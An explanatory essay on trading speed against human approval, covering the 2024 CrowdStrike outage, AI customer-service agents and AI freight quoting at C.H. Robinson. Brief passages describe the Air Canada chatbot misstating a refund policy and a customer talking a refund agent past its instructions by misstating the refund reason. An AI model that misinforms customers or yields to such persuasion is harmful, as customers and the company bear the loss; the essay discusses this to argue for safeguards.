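Security software can only contain attacks it recognises, so its makers keep sending it new detection rules. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty set, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but it took about ten days to get nearly all the computers working again.

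### Why rules went out faster than software

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. Occasional software releases change the sensor's code, while detection rules, which CrowdStrike calls *Rapid Response Content*, define what the existing code looks for.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025) records a September 2024 hearing at which Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, explained why the company needed to send updates quickly. Threats sometimes change by the minute, and what the company learns from an attack on one customer can protect all the others. Intruders' average breakout time that year was about 48 minutes, so a rule that arrived a few hours late could miss the important part of an intrusion. CrowdStrike released new rules 10 to 12 times a day and sent them to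 all customers in one session.

CrowdStrike released software much more slowly than rules. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company tested each new version, ran it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters and then offered it to everyone. Customers could keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind. They couldn't delay the rules in this way, because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code.

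Customers could therefore approve or reject software releases, but not the rules that arrived every couple of hours. An automatic check called the Content Validator examined each rule before release. A program can crash on bad data as well as bad code, although it was not unreasonable to treat the two differently.

CrowdStrike also sent out all its rules at the same speed, however urgent they were. It says the 19 July update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so delaying it by a few hours would probably have done little harm.

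### A form with 21 fields and 20 values

CrowdStrike's engineers write rules by filling in templates (CrowdStrike, 2024). In February 2024 the company released a version of the sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse *named pipes*, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

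The mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months because the tests and the first four rules all had a *wildcard* in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never read the missing value. The staged release of the software in February could not expose the fault either, because nothing triggered it yet. Knight Capital's gradual installation had failed to reveal its fault for the same reason.

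One of the two new rules on 19 July required a specific value in field 21. The Content Validator checked the rule against the written definition, which also had 21 fields, and passed it. CrowdStrike relied on the validator, the template's original tests and the success of the earlier rules, and released the new rules without running them on a working sensor.

On customers' computers, the sensor looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read past the end. The code had no *bounds check*, which would have prevented the crash by confirming that an entry exists before the program reads it.

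When this error occurs in an ordinary application, usually only that application crashes. The sensor ran partly in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Meyers told Congress that security software needs to run there to see everything that happens on a machine and to stop intruders from switching the software off.

### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

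CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27. Crashes averaged about 109,000 a minute over that period. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout were unaffected. This probably included many office machines in the Americas, since it was just after midnight in New York, but it was early afternoon in Sydney.

Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not fix computers that had already crashed. Those computers had the faulty file saved on disk, and the sensor loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malicious programs that launch before other software. A computer could therefore crash again each time it restarted, before it could download a correction.

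At first, someone had to go to each machine, restart it and delete the file. CrowdStrike then developed a USB drive that deleted the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced a method that didn't require anyone to be at the machine. Meyers said most of the recovery happened after that. Mike Ezell, a congressman from Mississippi, pointed out that in rural areas it could have taken days to get the right technician to the site.

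By 29 July, the number of sensors online was about 99% of its level the week before the update, and CrowdStrike notes that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The time taken to stop the update is a poor measure of the damage, because a crashed computer kept costing its owner money until somebody repaired it.

### What the outage cost

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were large because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres could not work normally.

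Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. The update affected about a quarter of these companies, including all the airlines. Affected companies lost an average of $44 million, but Claims Journal (2024) reports that the average ranged from $6 million in manufacturing to $143 million for airlines.

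Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, estimated these figures with a model rather than taking them from companies' accounts. The estimate omits smaller companies, most foreign ones, public services and knock-on losses, so the worldwide total was probably higher.

Parametrix expected insurers to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that two years later the airline was suing one insurer over a $5 million share, while seven others had paid. At the hearing, Congressman William Timmons asked how CrowdStrike would compensate affected people and businesses. Meyers answered that the company was helping customers get back online and rebuilding their trust. A company that does not pay for most of the damage has less reason to slow its releases, although losing customers would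 also be expensive.

### What a staged rollout costs and saves

In a staged rollout, a faulty rule crashes only the first group of machines if the company notices in time. But when the rule is correct, as it almost always is, the other machines get it later.

An example with invented numbers shows how the length of the wait matters. Suppose that:

- A security company protects 10 million computers and releases one disastrous update every ten years.
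- Each crashed computer costs its owner $500.
- A staged rollout starts with 1% of the machines, and the company always finds the fault before releasing the update to the rest.
- For each hour that the other machines wait for new rules, intruders succeed 9.9 more times a year, at a cost of $5 million each time.

| Wait before the other 99% receive new rules | Cost of crashes per year | Cost of extra intrusions per year | Total |
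|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $0 | $500 million |
| 2 hours | $5 million | $99 million | $104 million |
| 10 hours | $5 million | $495 million | $500 million |
| 24 hours | $5 million | $1,188 million | $1,193 million |

A two-hour wait cuts the total cost by almost 80%, but a full day's wait more than doubles it. Most of the benefit comes from having a first group at all. Once the company has had time to find the fault, waiting longer only adds to the cost of intrusions.

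The rate of one disaster in ten years is loosely based on CrowdStrike's record. Meyers said the company had released 10 to 12 updates a day for more than a decade, or about 40,000 in total, and knew of no earlier failure of this kind. But one event is very weak evidence of a rate, and the number of extra intrusions is a guess. If that number were ten times smaller, even a 24-hour wait would be much cheaper than releasing everything at once.

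The third assumption is the most important. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, even though computers were crashing around the world. If a timer had sent the same rules to everyone an hour after the first group got them, they would have gone out before the company stopped them. With a timer, the rollout continues unless the company stops it in time. It is safer to make each stage wait until data from the previous group show that its machines are still working. Software can make that check in minutes without a person approving every rule.

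In a staged rollout, some machines also have to receive the update first. Microsoft suggests that organisations put less valuable machines in the early groups and more valuable ones in later groups. This limits the damage from a faulty update, but the machines an intruder would most like to reach get the newest rules last. Each customer also has a reason to let others test the update. If nearly all customers chose the last group, the early groups might be too small or too unusual to reveal a fault.

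### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check on 25 July 2024 and changed its tests to try a specific value in every field. It also began testing each new rule on its own systems before release. Meyers said the company now treated rules like code, a practice he did not believe was standard in the industry.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to its own machines first, then to early adopters, and then releases them generally. Customers choose when each group of their machines receives rules, and can delay them further or refuse them. Meyers warned that delayed machines will lack the latest threat information. He also said CrowdStrike can't override a customer's choice, even for an urgent threat. A customer who has put critical servers on a slow schedule may therefore have to change the setting during an emergency.

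CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. Customers can *pin* a machine to a particular version of the rules until they choose to change it. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode without human help, which addresses the slowest part of the 2024 recovery.

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says security companies in the company's partner program must release updates in stages and monitor the results. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that since April 2025 they have had to meet the program's new requirements to keep the right to sign antivirus drivers, the parts of their software that run in the kernel. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* quotes David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that companies that don't meet the requirements can't be partners.

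Like the SEC's Market Access Rule for brokers, a shared requirement makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage. But it may not end competition on speed, because Microsoft's public descriptions do not mention a minimum wait between stages. Microsoft is also an unusual regulator because it competes with the security companies it supervises. It lets customers of its own security product, Defender, apply daily updates less often on critical servers and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

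Microsoft is also trying to make failures less severe. In mid-2025 it gave some security companies a preview of tools for running their products outside the kernel, where a crash would affect only the product. CrowdStrike says it will adopt such tools when they work as well as kernel access, which it still considers critical. In August 2025 Microsoft released *quick machine recovery*, which can send a repair to computers that fail to start. It is on by default in the home edition of Windows 11, but administrators have to turn it on in the business editions.

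Congressman Eric Swalwell reminded the hearing that a faulty update from the security company Symantec had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, moving code out of the kernel and adding automatic recovery to a working state. CrowdStrike and Microsoft made similar changes 17 or 18 years later.

### Has slower release weakened protection?

The staged rollout did not immediately reduce the number of updates. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 a day two months after the outage. Any loss of protection would therefore come from rules arriving later or from customers delaying or refusing them.

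CrowdStrike's anniversary account doesn't state how much later the average computer now receives a rule, or how many intrusions succeeded during the wait. Intruders' average breakout time fell in 2025, which makes each hour of delay riskier. Criminals were also changing their methods, so that fall is not evidence that slower updates helped intruders.

Comparing machines that receive rules early with those that receive them late would not settle the question either, because customers tend to put test machines in the early groups and critical servers in the late ones, and the two are not equally attractive to intruders. A security company could get a much better answer by randomly choosing which of a set of similar machines receive a rule first, then comparing how many intrusions succeed in each group before the rest get it.

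## Customer service agents that answer and act during the conversation

A caller notices a silence of a few seconds, so there is very little time for anyone to approve what an automatic system is about to say. A security company, by comparison, can hold back a new detection rule for hours. Companies now use AI to suggest replies for employees to send, to answer customers directly, and to make refunds, bookings and account changes. The time available for approval differs a lot between these jobs, because a customer who expects an immediate reply may not need an immediate refund.

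### How long a customer will wait

In ordinary conversation, the most common gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* notes that this is close to the fastest human reaction time, even though finding and preparing a single word takes more than 600 milliseconds. People respond this quickly by planning their answer while the other person is still talking. The timing is similar across languages, and *Human turn-taking development* cites an analysis of 24 languages in which the gap averaged 59 milliseconds.

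*Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out that a large share of these quick responses are brief acknowledgements or start with a filler, which can give the speaker time to think. A voice agent can use fillers too, but they don't give an approver enough time. Reading a 15-word reply at 240 words a minute takes almost four seconds, nearly 20 times the usual gap between turns.

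Written chat is slower. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 680,676 support chats on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. The average reply took 15 seconds, partly because each employee was handling about three chats at once. A four-second check would fit within that time, though it would take up an employee's attention.

Callers often wait longest before the conversation starts, and some hang up. If callers give up at a steady rate and would tolerate five minutes on average, 18% will have left after one minute, 33% after two and 63% after five. Callers who leave don't fill in a satisfaction survey, so a company that looks only at its ratings may underestimate how much harm its queue does.

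### Suggesting replies to an employee

Software can speed up a conversation without messaging the customer itself. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studies a company that sells business software and has most of its support staff in the Philippines. An assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, read each chat and suggested replies and technical documents. Only the employee saw the suggestions and could edit or ignore them.

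The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two trainers. This let the researchers compare employees who already had the assistant with those who did not, while adjusting for each person's usual performance and experience. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 employees, 1,636 of whom got the assistant.

Employees with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, down from 43 minutes, and employees handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed. Managers chose who got the assistant first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot showed similar gains.

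Human approval added little delay here because an employee was already in the conversation. The employee spent most of each chat diagnosing the problem, so a good suggestion could save far more time than it took to read.

Less skilled employees gained the most, resolving 30% more problems an hour. The quality of the most skilled employees' chats fell slightly, yet they followed the suggestions more closely over time. They were free to reject suggestions but still accepted some that made their work worse.

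*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomised experiment on Taobao. AI-suggested diagnoses and solutions made chats shorter and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce repeat contacts about the same problem. With the suggestions, the top-rated fifth of employees got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. They used the suggestions less than their colleagues did, so too much trust in the AI is an unlikely explanation. They also spent more time away from each chat, perhaps because they used the time saved to serve other customers.

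Paperwork is sometimes the slow part of a human decision. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that they now type a request to an AI tool instead. An adviser still decides to issue the code, so nearly all of the time saved comes from work that needed no judgement.

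### Klarna lets software answer alone

The Swedish payments company Klarna let an assistant that used OpenAI's technology answer customers directly. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. According to Klarna, customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were as satisfied as with human agents. Klarna said the assistant did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents.

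These are the company's own figures, and the comparison of times may overstate how much faster the assistant is. Software is most likely to succeed with simple questions, so if the 2-minute figure leaves out chats that people had to handle, part of the improvement comes from comparing easy cases with all cases.

If 700 people each work 160 hours a month, 2.3 million conversations take about 3 minutes of paid time each. Customers probably spent the other 8 minutes queueing, waiting while the employee handled other chats, and typing their own messages. An assistant that can hold thousands of chats at once removes much of that delay, even if it writes no faster than a person.

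In 2025 Klarna began bringing human agents back. The company had found that it needed experts for complicated cases, according to Chum (2026) in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*. The Polish title means "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but the 700 in Klarna's announcement was a measure of workload, not a count of dismissals.

In November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that works through WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) says the assistant will find and buy a product, and the customer will pay only when the product arrives. This gives the customer some time to notice a wrong purchase before paying for it.

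### Who answers for a chatbot's mistake

Even an assistant that only answers questions can cost its company money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

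Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

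A legal commentary, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), says the ruling incrementally develops earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling concerns a false statement, so it does not settle what happens when an AI agent makes an unwanted booking or closes the wrong account.

The chatbot gave its wrong answer during a single conversation, but Moffatt needed 15 months to get a ruling. Few customers would persist that long over a few hundred dollars, so companies pay for only some of their chatbots' errors and have less reason to review the answers.

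### When software handles the whole case

Companies choose which results to announce, so a field experiment is more reliable evidence. In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent that could handle standardised problems from start to finish. The agent took over suitable chats, about 6% of the total, for 302 randomly chosen employees, while 345 others kept answering every chat themselves.

A human remained on the loop, as each of the agent's chats had an assigned employee who could watch and take over. A monitoring program also transferred chats to that employee if the agent couldn't handle the problem or the customer seemed frustrated.

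The agent made suitable chats about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings of them fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts did not change significantly in the main analysis, but a more detailed hour-by-hour version showed an increase, so the agent may have solved slightly fewer problems than people did.

Employees who worked with the agent paid more attention to their remaining chats, switching away from them less often, and ratings of those chats rose by 0.09 points. Across all chats, the agent reduced the time spent by about 3% without a clear change in quality.

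Wang and colleagues also matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled alone:

| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| The program handed over a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
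| The program handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | 50% longer | 6 percentage points higher | 0.93 lower |
| The employee took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

The study measured length on a logarithmic scale and quoted the results as if they were percentages. Converting them to actual percentages makes little difference for small changes, but it raises the figure in the first row from 48% to 64.6%. The table shows the converted figures.

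Employees had to finish almost two-thirds of the chats. When they took over because of a technical problem, the customer lost some time but rated the service as highly as if a person had handled the whole chat. Employees did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. They sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution, perhaps because they thought the conversation could no longer go well. Some of these customers might have been hard to please anyway, and matching chats on customers' history can't fully correct for that.

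The chats that the agent finished alone were by far the fastest, cutting the time in half, and their customers did not come back more often. But those customers rated the service almost a full point lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked the agent's way of communicating.

AI agents have improved greatly since mid-2024, and some companies now let them finish many more cases. Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026) cites analysts who say that Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of customer support issues without a person in the latest quarter, up from 33% in the previous one. Support costs per booking fell by 17% in a year. In August, PYMNTS's *Airbnb Tests AI Search After Automating 45% of Support* (2026) had reported nearly 45%, so the two figures may count different things. Either could also include some customers who gave up, since a case can end without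 a person stepping in and still be unsolved.

### What an agent may spend

Software companies now sell agents that can refund customers. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division added one to its customer service software around the start of December 2026.

*How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns*, from the voice-agent vendor Simba Voice, suggests capping the refunds an agent can issue at $50 for an ordinary return and $100 for a shipping problem that is clearly the company's fault. A person would decide on anything larger, and the agent must not tell the caller whether that refund will be approved.

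Simba Voice recommends writing these limits both in the agent's instructions and in the program that pays the refund. A language model may ignore an instruction or let a customer talk it out of one, but the program will still reject a $150 refund. The $50 limit is weaker because the vendor's sample program takes the reason for the refund from the request. A customer who convinces the agent that an ordinary return was a shipping problem can therefore get up to $100.

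A limit of this size can make sense even if customers don't mind waiting. Suppose reviewing a refund costs $1 in employee time, 2% of refunds are wrong, and the employee catches 80% of those. Review then saves an average of 1.6% of the refund, which is more than $1 only for refunds above $62.50.

A limit on each refund does not limit the total. If a fault makes an agent approve every request, 500 refunds of $50 cost $25,000. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a developer building an agent for online shops proposes a limit of $200 or the value of the order, and an automatic pause after a series of errors. The pause works only if the software can recognise an error, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to report it. A cap on total refunds per hour would therefore also be useful.

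The size of a payment is also a poor guide to how difficult a request is. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to exchange an item if the replacement is in stock and otherwise wants a refund. An agent can easily miss the second half of that instruction, or cancel a whole order when the customer meant one item. The paper's system handles routine requests quickly and sends complicated ones through extra steps. Before it changes a record, it checks that it has the right order, item and sequence of actions.

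In tests with simulated retail and airline customers, the system succeeded more consistently on complicated retail requests in all three versions, but results across all retail tasks were mixed. In most of the cases the system singled out, the conflict emerged only during the conversation, for example when the agent looked up the order or the customer changed their mind. A company that sorts requests only at the start would miss many of these cases. The extra checks are automatic, so this approach reduces errors without bringing back human approval.

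Human approval would often be feasible, though, because a refund does not have to go through during the conversation. A card refund commonly takes days to reach the customer's account, so letting an employee stop a suspicious payment the same evening would add almost no delay. The agent could tell the caller that it has submitted the request, but it should not announce a refund that somebody may still stop, because the promise is harder to take back than the money, as Air Canada discovered.

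### Waiting time or wages

The pressure to answer immediately is weaker in customer service than in trading because customers usually can't take their problem to a competitor. Only the shop that sold a pair of shoes can refund them. If the shop answers slowly, it may lose the customer's next order, whereas a freight company that quotes late can lose the current shipment to a rival.

The pressure to save wages is easier to see. Klarna described its assistant's work in numbers of employees, and Airbnb's support cost per booking fell. Turnover also makes call centres expensive to staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of agents leave each year and that each departure costs a US employer $10,000 to $20,000.

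A company can usually shorten its customer service queue by hiring, so a long queue partly reflects a decision not to pay people who would sometimes sit idle. An AI agent that removes the queue provides faster service without that expense, which makes it hard to tell whether the company adopted it for speed or to save on wages.

Alibaba's experiment is some evidence against waiting time as the main reason for automating customer service, since customers gave the fastest chats low ratings. But employees there already replied within about 15 seconds, so the result is weak evidence about companies whose customers wait 20 minutes. Wages probably explain more of the automation than waiting does, at least for requests made after a purchase.

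A better test would randomly assign customers to an AI agent or a person, and to an immediate answer or the usual wait. If customers who get an immediate answer return to buy more often, whoever gives it, speed is valuable in itself. If they don't return more often, a company that still prefers the AI agent is mainly saving wages. Comparing the AI agent with a person who answers equally fast would show what customers lose when the company removes the person.

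Staffing after the change could also help show whether a company automated to reduce waiting or to save wages. A company that wants shorter waits has a reason to keep enough employees to help quickly when the agent hands over a case, while one that wants to save wages can cut staff until customers who need a person wait as long as they did before. Most call centres already record that wait, so researchers could compare waits before and after the change without running an experiment.

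## Freight prices quoted by software in half a minute

A manufacturer with a truckload of goods to move can ask several companies for a price, unlike a customer waiting for a refund. Many of these companies are *freight brokers*, which own few trucks or none. A broker agrees on a price with the customer, called the *shipper*, then hires a trucking company for less and keeps the difference. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest brokers, now lets an AI agent send prices without waiting for an employee.

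### A price before there is a truck

According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), the freight broker C.H. Robinson becomes responsible for delivering a shipment when it accepts an order. It then buys most of its truck transport on the *spot market*, where brokers and truckers agree a price for each load. The quote therefore depends on an estimate of what a truck will cost. If the estimate is too low, the broker may have to move the load at a loss.

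The company has little room for error. In its North American trucking division, transport cost about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue in 2025. On a $2,000 load, that leaves about $295 for staff and all other expenses. If hiring a truck became 15% more expensive after the company quoted the load, only about $40 would remain. Truck costs rose about 15% in December 2025, much faster than contract prices at the rival broker RXO, according to AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 RXO Inc Earnings Call*.

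An employee who checks a quote may notice that the estimate looks wrong, but the shipper may choose another broker in the meantime, in which case even an accurate quote earns nothing. A shipper can also wait for several quotes and take the cheapest, so this is not quite a latency race like those in trading. There seem to be no public figures on how much each minute of delay reduces a broker's chance of winning a load. Guthrie (2026), in *Descartes' new Spot solution helps freight forwarders win more shipments*, describes a product that its seller says will bring in more business through faster quoting.

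### From 20 minutes to 32 seconds

In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* (2026), Damon Lee, C.H. Robinson's finance chief, gave the fullest account of the change. All the figures in the table, including Lee's, come only from the company.

| | When employees did it | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of quote requests answered | 60–65% | 100% |
| Time to send a quote | 17–20 minutes | 2 minutes 13 seconds in 2024, about half a minute in 2026 |
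| Time to accept an emailed order | Up to 4 hours | Under 90 seconds |

In June 2026, chief executive Dave Bozeman gave nearly the same figures for quotes, with a response time of 31 seconds instead of Lee's 32 (Fortune, *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes*, 2026).

If the times cover similar requests, about 90% of the reduction came with the 2024 version, which already answered requests without an employee. Later improvements saved another 101 seconds but may have won few extra loads, since a shipper who reads quotes by email is unlikely to choose a broker within two minutes of asking.

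It is less clear how much judgement the company removed. Mark Albrecht, its vice president for AI, said in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson leveraging AI tools to answer email requests for quotes* that customers had been waiting for a person just to pass along a price from the company's pricing software. Lee instead describes employees who worked out a price from five to ten pieces of information, whereas the agent can use tens of thousands. Each description may be accurate for different requests. An employee who copied a price into an email was doing clerical work, like the NYSE specialists who typed in quotes by hand, but could still notice an absurd price.

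Most of the delay in handling orders was time spent waiting in a queue. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson delivers on AI, but investors still skeptical* (2025) quotes Albrecht as saying that shipments waited up to four hours for a person to reach them in an email inbox, and that more than 5,200 customers no longer had to wait. Faster acceptance also lets the broker start looking for a truck sooner.

C.H. Robinson (2026) analysed its truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found that those with AI-handled orders and appointments got to market 11% faster on average and had 7% better on-time pickups. These are correlations, and the AI agents may have handled simpler shipments than employees did. The analysis covers orders and appointments, so it doesn't show whether the quotes were accurate.

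### 600,000 requests a year or 11,000 emails a day

Lee said the North American division receives about 600,000 quote requests a year. But in 2024 the company said it received more than 11,000 emails a day asking for truckload prices. That would be about 2.8 million a year counting only working days, or 4 million counting every day.

Lee may have been counting only the requests that reach the AI agent. In 2024 the agent handled 2,000 a day, or between 500,000 and 730,000 a year. A single request can also produce several emails, though the average would have to be about five to seven to account for the whole gap. The company has not publicly reconciled the two figures.

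The difference affects what "100%" means. If the agent answers 600,000 requests out of 2.8 million to 4 million, it handles 15% to 21% of them, and employees or other systems handle the rest.

It also affects how strong the pressure for speed looks. If there were 600,000 requests and each quote took an employee a full 20 minutes, answering the missing 35% to 40% would have taken about 40 more full-time employees, plus some extra for busy periods, in a division that already had more than 5,000. If the unanswered requests were as valuable as Lee suggests, it is odd that the company did not hire those people years earlier. With several million requests, answering them by hand would have cost much more, and the decision not to do so would be easier to understand.

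### A strategy that changes every few minutes

C.H. Robinson has removed two approval steps from its freight pricing. Previously, an employee had to send each quote before the customer could accept it, and managers had to decide when to change the pricing strategy behind the quotes, such as how much profit to seek on each load and how many loads to try to win.

According to Lee, the company used to set a strategy and review the results at the end of the month or quarter, so a strategy could run unchanged for as long as 90 days. Now staff set a strategy at 8 a.m. on Monday, and by 8:05 the software is testing whether it produces the expected volume and profit. If it doesn't, the software changes it two minutes later. Lee says this happens hundreds of times a day.

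The second change is probably more important because a bad strategy affects every quote based on it, not just the price of one load.

People still choose the goals. Engineers decide what information the software uses and what it tries to achieve. In C.H. Robinson's *LeanAI* slides, the team responsible for a customer sets and maintains a pricing strategy based on that customer's goals. The agent then emails the quote, and the team gives feedback to improve later ones. The slides label this last step "Human in the Loop", but it is after-the-fact review because the customer has already received the price.

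Lee did not mention a limit on how far the software may move a price without a person's approval, and the slides do not show one. The company may well have such limits, which would matter more than the Monday morning meeting if the software started making the same mistake on every load.

### When the price is wrong

C.H. Robinson does not appear to have published how often its agent misprices a load or how much those mistakes cost, and there seems to be no independent study of the quotes. In its annual report, the company warns that it may have to carry freight at a loss when market prices rise above those in its contracts, but this was a risk long before AI. The report's paragraph on AI risks lists litigation, privacy and security, among others, but not wrong prices.

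Shippers accept underpriced quotes more often than overpriced ones, so pricing errors do not cancel out. Suppose half of a broker's quotes are $150 too low and half are $150 too high. If shippers accept half of the low quotes and a tenth of the high ones, five of every six loads the broker wins are underpriced. Those six loads bring in an average of $100 less than the broker intended, even though its quotes were right on average.

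Frequent adjustment can help with this. If a strategy is winning suspiciously many loads, software can raise prices within minutes, while a monthly review might let the losses continue for weeks. But the broker learns what a load costs only when it hires the truck. Until then, a strategy based on a bad estimate of truck costs may appear to be working well.

Even so, losses would build up slowly enough for people to intervene. At 600,000 requests a year, the agent sends about 68 quotes an hour. If every quote were $200 too low and shippers accepted a quarter of them, the broker would lose about $3,400 an hour, whereas Knight Capital lost about $170,000 a second. A person who checked the previous day's loads each morning could catch the problem before it seriously threatened a company of this size. The software could also hold any quote far from recent prices on the same route for an employee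 to review, which would delay only the unusual ones.

### Volume, profit and staff

The North American division's operating profit rose from $531 million in 2024 to $622 million in 2025. About $65 million of that $91 million increase came from a wider gap between what customers paid and what transport cost. Another $26 million came from lower personnel expenses. The division's average headcount fell 9.4%, after falling 11.9% the year before.

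C.H. Robinson credits its software for pricing shipments and hiring trucks for the higher profit per shipment. This is plausible, but the accounts don't show how much of the gain came from answering sooner and how much came from setting better prices or hiring cheaper trucks. Better prices might have raised profits almost as much even if employees had still taken 20 minutes to send them.

The division's truck freight volume grew by only 1% in 2025, though the company says this was much better than the Cass Freight Index, a measure of the wider freight market. Volume is a poor test of faster quoting. If Lee's figure of 600,000 is correct, at most 240,000 requests a year used to go unanswered. Turning all of them into shipments would add less than 1% to the 37 million the whole company manages.

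Results for 2026 are similarly hard to interpret. FinancialContent's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) reports upbeat Q3 2026* (2026) gives revenue growth of 29.5% over the same quarter of 2025, with an unchanged operating margin of 5.1%. Freight prices were rising, and a broker's revenue rises with them even if it moves the same number of loads.

BNN Bloomberg's *C.H. Robinson to buy RXO for US$5.8B* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that C.H. Robinson reduced its headcount over the previous year as AI agents took over pricing and other work. Management told analysts in January 2026 that it would not need to replace those employees when freight volume recovered, according to a Chinese summary in StatementDog's *羅賓遜全球物流 (CHRW) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Needing fewer staff therefore gave the company a reason to automate quoting even if no shipper cared how long a quote took.

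### How rivals responded

If speed wins loads, slower brokers should lose business until they automate too. RXO followed C.H. Robinson in automating spot quotes, including an AI agent for them among the tools it presented in February 2026 (MarketBeat, 2026), about two years after C.H. Robinson's agent was answering 2,000 requests a day. By May, RXO's software had handled about 500,000 calls, and management said AI had increased volume and profit per load (MarketBeat, *RXO Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Zacks' *Can RXO's Agentic AI and Digital Bidding Reshape Brokerage?* reports that bidding on RXO's online platform had become more than ten times faster.

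This is consistent with competition on speed, but also with other explanations. RXO lost money in 2024 and 2025, so it had a strong reason to cut costs. FreightWaves' *Another tough quarter so RXO emphasizes its AI tools, spot market growth* (2026) reports that RXO's brokerage headcount fell by a mid-teens percentage in a year while productivity rose by 19%. Language models also became cheaper and better for every broker at the same time. There is no public evidence that RXO lost loads because it quoted late, or won them back by quoting faster.

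Automation did not protect RXO from a sudden rise in truck costs. FreightWaves' *RXO’s tech turnaround* reports that RXO's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell to 0.6% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, from 1.5% a year earlier. Spot prices had risen before RXO could raise its contract prices, and a faster quote can't change a price that a customer has already agreed to.

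C.H. Robinson's warning to investors is better evidence that brokers feel pressure to automate. The company lists competitors' use of AI as a risk and says that failing to keep up could raise its costs, lower its productivity and make it less competitive. But the warning emphasizes costs more than how quickly brokers answer emails.

In October 2026 C.H. Robinson agreed to buy RXO for $5.8 billion. The same month, it extended its AI agents to international freight, where they cut quoting times from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). Smaller companies can buy quoting software from vendors such as Descartes, so fast quotes may soon do little to distinguish one broker from another.

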